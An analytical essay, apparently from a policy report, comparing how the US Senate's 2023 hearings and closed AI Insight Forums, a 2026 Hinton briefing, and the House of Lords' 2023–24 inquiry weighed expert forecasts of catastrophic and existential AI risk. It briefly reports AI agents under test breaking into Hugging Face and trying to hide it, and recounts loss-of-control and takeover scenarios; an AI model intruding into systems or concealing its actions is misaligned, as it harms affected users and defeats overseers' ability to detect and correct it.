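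The July witnesses had time to build on one another's answers. Amodei said that some models would pass tests and later prove dangerous, so the government also needed a way to recall models. Russell added that recalls would work only if companies first had to report failures. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, replied that consumers often ignore recalls and that a regulator would need real enforcement powers. If LeCun had been on the panel, the witnesses might have spent that time arguing over whether the danger existed.

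Low attendance also helped. Only four senators asked questions in the two-and-a-quarter-hour hearing, an average of about 34 minutes each, including opening statements. The average in May was less than 14 minutes.

This defence is stronger for biological weapons than for loss of control. Anthropic could test whether its models gave useful help to someone planning an attack, and senators could ask what it had found. Nobody could test a superhuman machine, because none existed, so the case for fearing one rested on forecasts and arguments about how it would behave. LeCun was as well qualified as Bengio to judge those. However closely a panel should reflect expert opinion, one sceptic among four witnesses would have made it much harder for Blumenthal to say that everyone agreed.

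The July hearing was still the better one on catastrophic risk. Its witnesses explained how AI might cause a disaster and what Congress could do about it, while LeCun had only a few scattered minutes on the subject in September. But Blumenthal came away from July with a shorter and more certain timeline than the witnesses had given him. He could have avoided that, without inviting a sceptic, by asking each witness what his dates referred to. Even together, the two hearings did not address the wider dispute between LeCun and the July panel. Both sides are in the Senate's published records, but Ossoff is the only senator who could have heard both in person, and nobody asked LeCun how Meta would regain control of a dangerous model after publishing it.

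## The Senate's closed AI Insight Forums

On 13 September 2023, six days before LeCun testified, more than 65 senators met to hear Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, along with Altman, Elon Musk and 19 other guests. It was the first of nine AI Insight Forums that Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, held between September and December. Senators from every committee could attend, so experts who disagreed could make their case to the same audience. But Schumer kept out the press and the public, and there is no official transcript. Outsiders know about the discussions mainly from what guests told reporters afterwards. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), on the website Tech Policy Press, is the fullest collection of these accounts.

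### An addition to hearings

Schumer announced the forums in June 2023. He cited experts who thought the world might be "wholly unrecognizable" within a few years, and said the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough. His ten proposed topics included copyright, the workforce and "guarding against doomsday scenarios".

He planned to run the forums alongside hearings so that Congress could produce policy within months rather than years, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The Senate was due to have held about a dozen hearings on AI by the end of the week of the first forum.

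Schumer hosted the forums with Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, both Republicans, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. The four called themselves the Senate AI Working Group and later wrote that they had wanted each forum to include experts with different perspectives, from companies, universities, think tanks, unions and civil rights groups. The minority witness rule did not apply, so Republicans who wanted to influence the guest list had to go through Rounds and Young.

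*Young, Colleagues Host First "AI Insight Forum" with Tech Leaders* (2023), from Senator Young's office, emphasised that the all-day first forum was open to the entire Senate. The hosts led the discussion and encouraged other senators to attend with their staff, but MeriTalk reported that those senators could not make remarks or ask questions. Most senators could therefore participate less than a junior member can at a hearing.

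The format did allow some confrontations. In July, Amodei had wanted to challenge supporters of open models, but none was on his panel. At the forum, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of large technology companies, criticised Meta's language model in front of Zuckerberg. They described the experience in their podcast episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023). Dozens of senators could hear the criticism but could not follow it up with Zuckerberg in the meeting.

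### A show of hands

Schumer asked the guests whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and told reporters afterwards that every hand had gone up. According to Fox News' *Warren blasts closed-door Senate AI meeting, calls for immediate regulation*, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended, also said that everyone in the room saw a role for government.

When the second forum met on 24 October, Schumer reminded its guests of the vote. One of them was Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had helped write the White House's AI principles. He told Miller that the vote had settled whether to regulate, but not what to regulate or how. He said that even guests from business were talking about "rules of the road", and that the rest was "a question of degree".

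That is a useful start, but it left unsettled nearly everything that had divided the witnesses in May. *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum* (Communications Daily, 2023) reported that the September guests included Altman and IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency and Krishna's colleague Montgomery had opposed creating any new agency, yet both companies could vote yes. The September guests split over the same question. Some wanted a new agency, while others preferred to rely on existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

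A raised hand did not show what danger the guest had in mind, either, since someone who feared human extinction and someone who wanted labels on fake election advertisements would both have voted yes. The guests also voted in front of two-thirds of the Senate, and it would have been awkward for an executive to be the only one who opposed any regulation. The guests would probably have disagreed if asked which AI systems the government should be able to keep off the market.

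Rounds, one of the hosts, was less certain than the vote suggested. He told the same guests that whether and how the government should regulate AI was still a matter of debate, as Elkind (2023) reported in *Here's what GOP Sen. Mike Rounds told Musk, Zuckerberg, other experts*. The guest list also affected the result. The investor Marc Andreessen did not attend until October, a week after publishing a manifesto that, in Miller's reading, appeared to equate regulating AI with murder.

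### Warren and Hawley against the closed door

Warren belonged to Schumer's leadership team but objected to the secrecy and the ban on questions. She said technology billionaires who wanted to lobby Congress could do it in public. "We have a forum for doing that. It's called a hearing," she told the Washington Examiner (*Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, 2023). At a hearing, senators could ask executives hard questions, sometimes under oath.

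Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee that had questioned Altman in May, was more concerned about the guests. He said the executives would tell senators how to write rules that benefited their companies, as he thought they had done with social media. He dismissed the invitations to labour leaders, civil rights activists and academics as an attempt to make the event look better. Hawley talked to reporters outside the forum but did not go in, according to Communications Daily (2023).

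Young called the criticism unhelpful and asked, "Who do they think should be on the list who's not on the list?" Rounds said that the more than 20 guests competed with one another and had different views about what to do. The two senators partly answered Hawley but not Warren, because a varied guest list would not let her question Zuckerberg or let the public check what he told the Senate. Rounds's argument also has a weakness, since companies that compete for customers may still agree on rules that would burden smaller rivals.

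Other critics of large companies were less troubled. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, thought an exchange of ideas was fine. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, found Warren's objection odd. Blumenthal had held a public hearing with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, the day before the forum. He defended private conversations because he had also met Smith privately. He had talked to Altman in private before praising his candour in May. An open hearing can therefore depend on closed meetings that the public does not know about, although the witness still has to answer questions in public.

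Civil society groups had objected before the first forum. In June 2023, Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses countries' AI policies, and the youth organisation Encode Justice wrote to Schumer. They asked him to publish the material from senators' earlier briefings, open future meetings to the public and consider people harmed by badly designed AI systems. Schumer kept the meetings closed, but his office published opening and closing remarks and many of the guests' written statements.

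The later forums were smaller and usually shorter. Miller's sources said that people could speak more freely at them than at a hearing, but not everyone got enough time to speak. At the fourth forum, 16 guests had two hours. Several people told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, chief executive of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of the time. Dominique Harrison, who studies technology and racial equity, said there was not enough time for her to raise her hand again. When Miller asked Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, what else she would have liked to discuss, she wrote back, "EVERYTHING." Schumer had admitted in *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate's Second AI Insight Forum* that the group could not explore every topic in as much detail as it wanted.

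### Seventeen people and thirty seconds

The eighth forum, on 6 December, covered doomsday scenarios and had a more varied panel than the July hearing. Bengio and Russell returned, Anthropic sent Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI sent Aleksander Mądry. Malo Bourgon came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about losing control of AI. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, was sceptical of such warnings. Two investors, Andrew Ng and Martin Casado, also took part.

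Apart from the four hosts, Miller lists only two senators who attended any of the forum, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla. Congressional staff filled more of the room than usual, but at most six senators heard the disagreement in person. More than 60 had attended the earlier forum with Zuckerberg and Musk.

Schumer opened by asking all 17 guests to give their p(doom) and their "p(hope)" in thirty seconds or less. No senator had asked the witnesses this in May, July or September. The question is not in his prepared remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), so the evidence that he asked it comes from people who were there. Schumer confirmed to Axios, in *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), that the topic had come up, but would not give his own figure. One guest, speaking anonymously, called the moment "kind of surreal" and said that the answers varied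 widely or that people declined to give one.

If all 17 guests used their thirty seconds, the round took eight and a half minutes. Thirty seconds is about 75 words at an ordinary speaking pace, enough to state two numbers and perhaps one reason for them. The forum ran from 10:30 to 12:30, according to the schedule in The Hill. Divided equally, those two hours would give each guest about seven minutes, even if the senators never spoke. The same calculation for the July hearing gives each of the three witnesses 45 minutes.

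Without a definition, the numbers would have been hard to compare. Axios described p(doom) as the probability that AGI would be disastrous for humanity. A guest who thought there was a 50% chance that somebody would build AGI this century, and a 20% chance of disaster if they did, could truthfully answer 20% if the question took AGI for granted, or 10% if it didn't. A guest who said zero might have believed that nobody would ever build AGI, or that engineers would soon build it and easily control it. Because "p(hope)" has no settled meaning, a p(doom) of 10% need not imply a p(hope) of 90%.

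Bourgon gave a p(doom) in double digits. He told Miller that he did not find an exact number very useful, because "a coin flip, or two heads in a row, or Russian Roulette" (50%, 25% and about 17%) were all unacceptably high. He was probably right that a government should act on any of them. But his argument could not persuade anyone who put the chance at zero, and the thirty seconds gave him little time to explain why his own estimate was so much higher.

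Omaar did not give a probability, but she put AGI in the same range as other hypothetical but unproven risks, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. This suggests a figure close to zero. The comparison is probably too reassuring. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays with more energy than any accelerator can produce have hit the Earth for billions of years without destroying it, but there is no comparable evidence about machines more capable than people.

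Russell rejected the question, telling Miller that the threat was "not a probability, it's a decision problem", because people were deciding what would happen rather than forecasting the weather. This is a good objection to a single p(doom), which combines a guess about the technology with a guess about what governments will do. But legislators still need probabilities to decide well. In July, Bengio had said that good regulation might make a rogue AI 100 times less likely. Schumer could have asked for one p(doom) with such regulation and another without it, and he would have learned more from the difference about what a law could achieve.

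### Who said zero

Russell also said that several guests had put their p(doom) at zero, and that this "coincided almost perfectly" with having a financial interest in AI. He found this disappointing, and was a little surprised that the senators had invited people with a stake in denying extreme risk to discuss it.

This recollection comes from one participant, who was firmly on the other side of the argument. In the remarks that Miller published, the participant did not name the people who said zero. At least six of the 17 ran, worked for or invested in companies that build or sell AI, but they included Kaplan and Mądry, whose chief executives had both warned the Senate of serious harm. Unless Kaplan or Mądry contradicted his own boss by saying zero, a financial interest did not always lead to that answer.

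Even a perfect match between money and belief would not show which came first. People who think AI is safe are presumably more willing to invest in it or start a company, and Bourgon's institute would have little reason to exist if the risk were zero. The pattern gives senators a reason to ask both kinds of guest for their evidence, but thirty-second answers left no time for that during the round.

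An answer of zero also needs more explanation than a small number. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so a legislator would want to know whether a guest meant zero or "very unlikely". Russell thought sceptics should be able to say how they would control a superhuman machine, and he told Miller that "nobody was putting their hand up" to say they knew how. That is a fair challenge to someone who expects such a machine, but a weaker one to someone who thinks nobody will build one for a very long time.

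Participants gave different accounts of what they had disagreed about. Okezue Bell, president of Fidutam, a responsible technology organisation, said that many guests expected AGI very soon and that they argued mostly over whether it should be the main worry, or whether discrimination and disinformation might grow into threats to society. Other guests described a clear divide over the extent of the risks and said that some people doubted AGI would come in the near term, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*. Schumer told reporters that the panel had been calmer than many experts outside. He also said that some guests were less alarmed about catastrophic risks than he had expected, Axios reported.

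These accounts could all be true. An hour on risks would allow several arguments, and a few answers of zero would make a panel sound calm to someone who had expected alarm. Without a transcript, nobody outside the room can tell whether Schumer was describing most of the guests or only those who surprised him. The closed format does not seem to have made everyone more forthcoming, since some guests declined to give a number even in private. Bourgon and Omaar were happy to explain their answers to a reporter afterwards.

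### Five pages each, and a consensus of four points

The organisers asked guests to submit written statements of up to five pages before the forum, as Bourgon (2023) noted in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*. The statements are public, and Schumer's office lists 15 of them in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, though Miller's list has 17 guests. The two without a listed statement are Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, and Huey-Meei Chang, a China specialist at Georgetown University. The office describes the documents as statements "made at the forum", but they are not a record of what people said there.

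In his statement, Bourgon argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. At the forum, one of his central points was that general AI would be different from earlier technology, so governments could not reuse the approach of the past fifty years. These arguments are compatible, but his statement sounds more pessimistic than his double-digit p(doom). "Expect" normally means that something is more likely than not, while a double-digit figure can be as low as 10%. He may have meant that people would lose control if developers carried on as they were, and given a lower overall figure because governments might stop them, but a senator who had read the statement could have asked him to clarify.

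Omaar's written and spoken positions were closer to each other. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) disputed the idea that AI developers were "playing God". A summary on the website of the Center for Data Innovation, where Omaar was also an analyst, adds her argument that new technologies often prompt claims that humanity has acquired a power beyond its control. Her comparison with particle accelerators made the same point more briefly. In his opening remarks, Schumer had introduced AGI as something people might see as a "digital god", the kind of language Omaar was warning against.

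Schumer said that he and Young would mostly lead the first of the two hours, on risks, and Rounds and Heinrich the second, on solutions. He asked guests to avoid comparisons with fire, electricity, nuclear power and biological weapons, and said that most uses of AI were less inherently dangerous than nuclear power or bioengineering. Few guests would have disputed that, but those who feared a catastrophe were worried about a small number of future systems, and the nuclear comparison was part of their argument about those systems. Some guests thought the forum should have spent more time on solutions.

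*Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) lists four points on which Schumer thought everyone could agree, but gives no forecast or probability. The fourth point is that research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend, is "key to decreasing existential risk". Anyone who had put that risk at zero two hours earlier could hardly agree, because a risk of zero cannot be reduced. A few senators heard the guests disagree, but nobody reconciled their views. The official record of the forum ends in agreement, so a reader would have to turn to the press to learn that some guests had denied there was any danger.

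### What reached the roadmap

The guests and lobbyists who spoke to Axios (2023) mostly said that the forums had been helpful and had brought together people who would not normally be in the same room, but had not yet produced tangible results. Fortune (2023) called the series a rare instance of bipartisan agreement and productivity. Young said in November that he had expected more disagreement about the role of government. Participants in the show of hands could agree that government had a role without saying what it was, which may help explain why he heard so little disagreement.

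The working group published its conclusions in May 2024 as a policy roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. The four senators said that more than 150 experts had taken part in the forums. They acknowledged that experts disagreed about how to define AGI and that much about it was uncertain. They asked the Senate's committees to define AGI with experts, estimate its likelihood and the size of its risks, and then develop a policy. They also encouraged companies to test their systems before release, and committees to consider rules based on what a system can do.

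This was a sensible list of questions, and it probably owed something to the December forum. Young had told reporters that day that there were many gradations between "doomsday" and "not doomsday", and that Congress needed a vocabulary and a method for measuring them. But Schumer had asked 17 experts about the likelihood of disaster, and five months later he and his colleagues passed the same question to the committees, whose traditional approach he had called insufficient. The roadmap gave the committees no estimates to start from.

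A coalition of civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, responded with a shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). They wanted firmer rules for harms that AI was already causing, and thought the senators had given industry too much influence. Hickok and Rotenberg similarly complained that the roadmap emphasised new funding for AI, said little about guardrails and mentioned data centres once. None of these critics was mainly concerned with AGI, so the roadmap disappointed people at both ends of the argument Bell had described.

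Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed to become law while Schumer led the majority. He blamed Republicans for abandoning the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, also blame the closed forums. They argue that without public sessions, neither the press nor voters understood the proposals or why they mattered. Closed sessions may have contributed, but Blumenthal and Hawley held public hearings the same year, with plenty of press coverage, and Congress did not pass their licensing framework either.

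### Hinton's briefing, September 2026

Closed sessions returned to the Senate three years later. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done. On 16 September, Sanders held a private briefing for members of Congress with Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun and won a Nobel Prize in 2024.

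Sanders, who had proposed a law to pause AI development, invited senators with a letter about the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in advance that the briefing would last an hour and that Hinton would appear with two other experts. They were Max Tegmark, who had helped to write the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. The announced list included no company executives, which removed one of Warren's and Hawley's objections from 2023. It also included nobody like Omaar or LeCun to argue the other side.

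Sanders could not call a hearing on his own because Republicans chaired the committees, and a private event was one of the few things he could organise without their consent. That does not explain why he closed it, since members can also invite experts to public panels in the Capitol. He invited both parties, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), which relied on NBC News. Warren, the leading critic of closed sessions in 2023, also attended.

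HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) pointed out that there were no minutes and no sworn testimony because the session was a briefing rather than a hearing. The public knows about it from what people told journalists afterwards. Hinton said that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to put safeguards in place. He added that predictions used to put superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) 30 or 50 years away, and that many researchers now said "only a few years". He called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl".

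NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) placed Hinton's one-year warning inside the briefing, while SBS and HuffPost Greece wrote that he gave it to reporters afterwards. SBS ran a headline saying that without safeguards, people will probably lose control within a year, but Hinton was talking about how long Congress had left to act, not predicting that control would be gone by then. Blumenthal similarly mixed up two forecasts in July 2023, and the transcript shows that the witnesses corrected him. Nobody can check what was said in the briefing this way, or find out whether Hinton told the members anything different from what he told the press.

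In 2023 Kennedy had asked Altman, Marcus and Montgomery to assume that someone might use AI to kill everybody. He now argued that even a 1% chance of humanity being in danger from a superior AI was enough to take seriously. Bourgon had reasoned the same way from a much higher probability. The argument gives members who disagree about the probability a reason to act together, but it doesn't establish how much they should do or what trade-offs they should accept. Kennedy doubted that Congress was ready to attempt a global solution.

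### An appeal to the next majority leader

Democrats won control of the Senate, starting in January, in the November 2026 midterm elections. Hickok and Rotenberg published their appeal on 30 November, the day before the party chose its leader. They called Schumer's closed forums a "consequential mistake" and asked whoever won the leadership to commit to a series of public hearings early in the new Congress, with a clear timetable for legislation. They wanted senators to hear from workers, teachers, parents, civil rights advocates and independent scientists, as well as people who had experienced AI's consequences.

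Their strongest argument is about the public record. Rotenberg had testified to the 9/11 Commission, which held public hearings even though its subject was national security. A discussion of p(doom) hardly seems to need more secrecy than that. An open eighth forum would have let the public see who put the probability at zero and let other experts challenge their reasons.

Opening the forums to the public would not have fixed the thirty-second limit, however. The 2023 hearings were public and still left witnesses' forecasts largely unexamined. Hickok and Rotenberg do not ask that experts with conflicting forecasts question one another, and most of the groups they list would testify about harms that people already experience. A senator could follow all of their advice and still not learn why Bourgon's p(doom) was in double digits and other people's was zero.

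Private discussion also continues outside the forums. In September, Cruz said he was working with Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune, on a bill about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were giving Senate staff comments on an unpublished draft. Staff often draft bills this way, and early comments can catch mistakes. But a public hearing on the finished text would be the first chance for many experts to say whether it addresses the dangers they expect.

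On 1 December, Senate Democrats again chose Schumer as their leader by secret ballot. He defeated Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, whose platform included limits on AI and data centres, according to CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*. NPR's *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader* (2026) reported that Schumer had pledged to focus on affordability and government accountability.

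## The House of Lords inquiry into large language models

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry into large language models in July 2023, the same month that Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified in Washington. A Senate committee can question witnesses about AI without stating its conclusions, but a British select committee, a group of members who examine one area of policy, normally ends an inquiry with a published report, and ministers must then reply to it. The Lords committee's members had to agree in writing on how likely an AI catastrophe was and how soon one might come, a task that the senators who wrote the May 2024 roadmap left to other committees.

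### An open call and 41 witnesses

The committee began by publishing a list of questions and inviting written answers by 5 September, according to the inquiry's web page, UK Parliament's *Large language models*. In Congress, by contrast, written statements come mainly from people a committee has already chosen as witnesses. The Lords asked how the models would develop over the next three years, what the greatest risks and opportunities would be, and how to improve confidence in such forecasts. In *RSS Evidence for Communications and Digital Lords Select Committee Inquiry* (2023), the Royal Statistical Society called for a centre to evaluate AI systems, arguing that good evaluation would make their development easier to predict.

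The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's final report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), lists 119 numbered submissions. The committee's 13 members and three staff had more than 900 pages of written evidence to consider. They also questioned 41 witnesses in 13 sessions between September and November, visited Google and University College London, and took advice from Michael Wooldridge, a computer science professor at Oxford. The committee published the evidence online and issued one report in the name of all its members, with no dissenting statement. The government then had two months to respond (Antoniou, 2024, *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*).

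At the first session, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, the Conservative who chaired the inquiry, told witnesses that the committee wanted to look at "the here and now" and at what large language models would do in the next three years, according to UK Parliament's transcript. These narrow limits were a sensible way to keep the inquiry manageable, but they meant the committee asked about one kind of AI over a short period, while many people who feared a catastrophe were worried about later systems.

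### Who wrote and who spoke

An open call lets people contribute whom a committee would not have thought to invite, but only those with a reason to reply will do so. Roughly a quarter of the submissions came from publishers, news groups, record companies and bodies representing writers, artists or other rights holders. The list of submissions does not include Anthropic, which had told senators about its study of biological weapons. It also omits the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, although the committee cited it in footnotes. The call asked about the next three years, so people who expected a disaster in ten years had little incentive to respond.

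The sceptics who did submit written evidence were blunt. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm, warned against letting large AI companies form a government-protected cartel because of "speculative claims of AI risk". Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute argued that current systems were "meaningfully different" from anything that could threaten humanity's existence. The committee also cited a company called Kairoi, which complained that talk of existential risk was distracting people from AI's opportunities.

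Large developers took the dangers more seriously, at least for models that anyone could download. Microsoft and Google said they supported open technology in general but wanted more guardrails on powerful open models. Google DeepMind added that once a model was openly available, people could get round any safeguards and nobody could reverse its spread. OpenAI wrote that it was working on tests for dangerous capabilities, though the science of measuring such risks was "still nascent".

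The committee called Microsoft and Google DeepMind to give oral evidence, but not OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, the Oxford Internet Institute or Kairoi. It also called Stuart Russell and Phil Blunsom, two of the three witnesses it later quoted on existential risk, neither of whom had submitted written evidence. As a result, nobody had to defend the charge of "speculative claims" in front of Russell, and members had no statement from him or Blunsom to study before questioning them.

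### One question to two professors

Russell and Blunsom appeared together on 19 September 2023, a few hours before LeCun testified in Washington. Blunsom was a professor at Oxford and chief scientist of Cohere, which builds and sells large language models. The panel's other two witnesses were Lyric Jain, who ran a company that tracks disinformation, and Chris Anley, chief scientist of a cybersecurity firm. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's transcript shows that the same nine members had heard a separate panel on the opportunities an hour earlier, so the Lords avoided the Senate's problem of separate audiences.

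Stowell opened by asking for a simple answer on whether large language models presented "limited risk or existential risk". In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Blunsom replied that he did not see a strong existential risk from these models, at least not one that called for a national response on the scale of that to nuclear proliferation or climate change. He put them in the "limited" category, but noted that experts would place different technologies in different categories.

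Russell did not "completely disagree" about the models as they then existed. He thought they were one piece of the puzzle of superintelligence, and that researchers were making rapid progress on the missing pieces, above all the ability to make and carry out long-term plans. Some of his colleagues thought there might be "as little as five years" left to work out what to do. He was slightly more conservative, but could not say with any certainty that it would take more than 20 years.

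The two professors largely agreed on Stowell's question, which was about large language models. They may have disagreed about what researchers would build next and how soon, but Blunsom kept his answer to large language models. He gave no date for superintelligence, and no member asked him for one.

Russell then explained that AI systems lacked the ability to plan in layers, as people do. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, could look 60 to 80 moves ahead, but 70 steps would cover less than a tenth of a second for a robot that sends its motors 1,000 commands a second. A person decides to attend a committee meeting, and only later which foot to move first. Russell said an AI system that could plan this way would be far more useful and far more dangerous. He and Blunsom could have argued productively about this kind of planning. If Blunsom thought it was decades away, the committee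 would have found a cause of any disagreement over timelines and could have looked for evidence on that narrower point.

Stowell, who had already warned the witnesses that not everyone would answer every question, moved on, "otherwise we will never get through all the specifics". By then, Russell had described how AI systems might shift public opinion until countries fought a nuclear war without knowing why, and Lord Griffiths had told him, "It frightened the life out of me." Baroness Harding brought the discussion back to risks that might emerge within one to three years. For most of the rest of the session, the witnesses talked about fraud, elections, medical advice and regulation.

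Members had no five-minute limit on their questions, and Harding used this freedom well when asking about nearer dangers. When Russell said that developers were trying to make AI systems safe instead of building safe AI systems, she asked for "the logical conclusion of that statement". He answered that regulators should treat AI like nuclear power and make developers prove safety in advance. An equally good follow-up on the five-year estimate would have taken perhaps two minutes.

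### "Highly likely not within the next decade"

The committee used "catastrophic" for much smaller disasters than Russell had described. It took its scale from the government's National Risk Register, where an event is catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or tens of billions of pounds of damage. The committee treated human extinction and loss of control separately, as existential risk.

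The inquiry concluded that catastrophic events were not likely within three years but that nobody could rule them out. It found that existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to do so "within the next decade". No Senate panel in 2023 had produced anything as definite. Because these conclusions state a likelihood and a period, readers can dispute them now or check them later, starting when the three years end in February 2027.

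For the smaller disasters, the committee relied on what "the majority of our evidence" suggested. It cited three companies that develop these models (Microsoft, Google and OpenAI), the Royal Academy of Engineering, the government's technology department, and the exchange between Blunsom and Russell. Neither professor had given a three-year forecast for an event that killed 1,000 people. Counting submissions to an open call is also a poor way to measure expert opinion, because the result depends on who chose to write.

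The committee also looked beyond its witnesses, citing research suggesting that language models could already identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic and explain how to engineer them. But it accepted that an attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably sophisticated facilities. In this passage, the committee did not mention Amodei's forecast on biological weapons, although the forecast's timeframe of two to three years fell within the period the committee was considering.

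The evidence for the ten-year judgement on existential risk was thinner. The committee quoted Blunsom without his qualification about a national response. It also quoted Russell's remark about 20 years but left out the five-year figure he had attributed to some of his colleagues, which was the only figure from either professor that directly conflicted with "highly likely not within the next decade". Someone who read only the report would think that Russell, the most worried witness, had mentioned only 20 years.

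The committee also cited a government paper in which some surveys gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. This could support the ten-year judgement, because if AI has to reach human level before it can threaten humanity's existence, the chance of such a threat by 2035 is at most 10%. The committee did not set out that reasoning, and its description of the likelihood of existential risk as a "remote chance" fits poorly with it. If "highly likely" means 90%, that leaves a 10% chance of human extinction within the decade, which few people would call remote.

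The committee cited three written submissions in this passage, from Andreessen Horowitz, the Oxford Internet Institute and Kairoi, and all three were sceptical of existential risk or treated it as a distraction. It also cited Arnav Joshi as someone who thought the subject distracting. Joshi, a lawyer, had appeared on a panel with two publishing representatives and an intellectual property specialist. For the views of those worried about existential risk, the committee relied on Russell, government papers and a news report. It acknowledged that experts had reached no consensus on the long-term likelihood, but did not explain why it found one side's view of the timing more convincing.

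The three-year judgement was easier to defend. Russell and Blunsom had both said that current models lacked important abilities, and a study the committee cited had found that AI agents could not yet carry out sophisticated attacks on their own. But Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told members that there were no agreed warning signs for an AI catastrophe. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot", and it made confidence about future risks harder to justify. The committee's account of what agents could not do was out of date by July 2026, when the agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

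The committee's most useful response to the uncertainty was to ask the new AI Safety Institute, a government body, to publish the engineering routes that might lead to a catastrophe and the warning signs for each. People who disagree about when a catastrophe might happen can still agree in advance on which signs they would expect first. The committee also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, and it wanted the Institute to encourage developers to build systems that were safe by design, as Russell had argued they should.

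The committee was more dismissive of concerns about existential risk in its executive summary than in its chapter on risk. It called them "exaggerated" in the summary, whereas in the chapter it hoped they would decline and noted that some experts still held them.

### Industry influence and the balance of the debate

The committee recognised that companies might have influenced what ministers worried about. It found that the risk of regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they oversee, was "real and growing". It reported concern that people focused narrowly on catastrophic risk were dominating the debate on AI safety, and that many of them had built the models in question. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor whose post is named after DeepMind, was among the witnesses who warned of capture. Members also noted that some organisations might gain from playing down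 risks as well as from exaggerating them.

The committee examined one conflict of interest closely. Ian Hogarth, who led the government's AI taskforce and then its Safety Institute, had invested heavily in AI companies. Members questioned him in public and spoke to the department's most senior official in private. They found no suggestion of a link between his investments and the change in policy, but recommended that people in such posts confirm publicly within six months that they had dealt with any conflicts. They also recommended that officials guard against groupthink by having outsiders systematically challenge their policies. That advice applied to the committee too, since it had just let two experts on superintelligence speak one after the other without debating it.

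Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, said the government had "pivoted" towards "the tunnel of safety and security risks". She spoke four weeks after Russell, on a panel with another computer scientist and the head of an innovation centre. McLean disagreed and thought the government's work was still balanced, whatever ministers said in public. Hogarth wanted to deal with urgent threats to national security first. The committee sided with Hall, deciding that the government had moved too far towards "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety", and asked it to promote innovation more.

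The committee cited Russell as one of its sources for that argument. It questioned the focus on making "AI systems safe" when the government might have been encouraging innovation, and footnoted the answer in which he used those words. Russell was contrasting that phrase with building "safe AI systems", a stricter demand that might keep some products off the market. The committee quoted him in full and accurately in its later chapter on risk, but a reader who saw only the earlier passage could think he supported the opposite view.

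Some readers gave more weight to the report's change of emphasis than to its call for safety tests. Whittaker's *Large language models and generative AI* reported that Stowell warned at publication against missing opportunities out of caution over "far-off and improbable risks". Air Street Press's *AI and the Future of Britain* described the report as a call to "reject the safety panic". It came from the investment firm of Nathan Benaich, a witness on the opportunities panel, and this interpretation suited the firm because it invests in AI. The committee had also written that relying on a few companies' voluntary promises would be naïve.

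### The government's reply and the Lords debate

Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, had partly conceded the point about balance when he gave evidence in November 2023, admitting that the government's tone had veered between innovation and risk. He hoped to give both equal emphasis in future. The government formally replied on 2 May 2024, about a month late, according to UK Parliament's list of publications. Stowell wrote back to Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, the same day, and Donelan answered two weeks later. Unlike questions for the record, this exchange concerned recommendations that were already settled.

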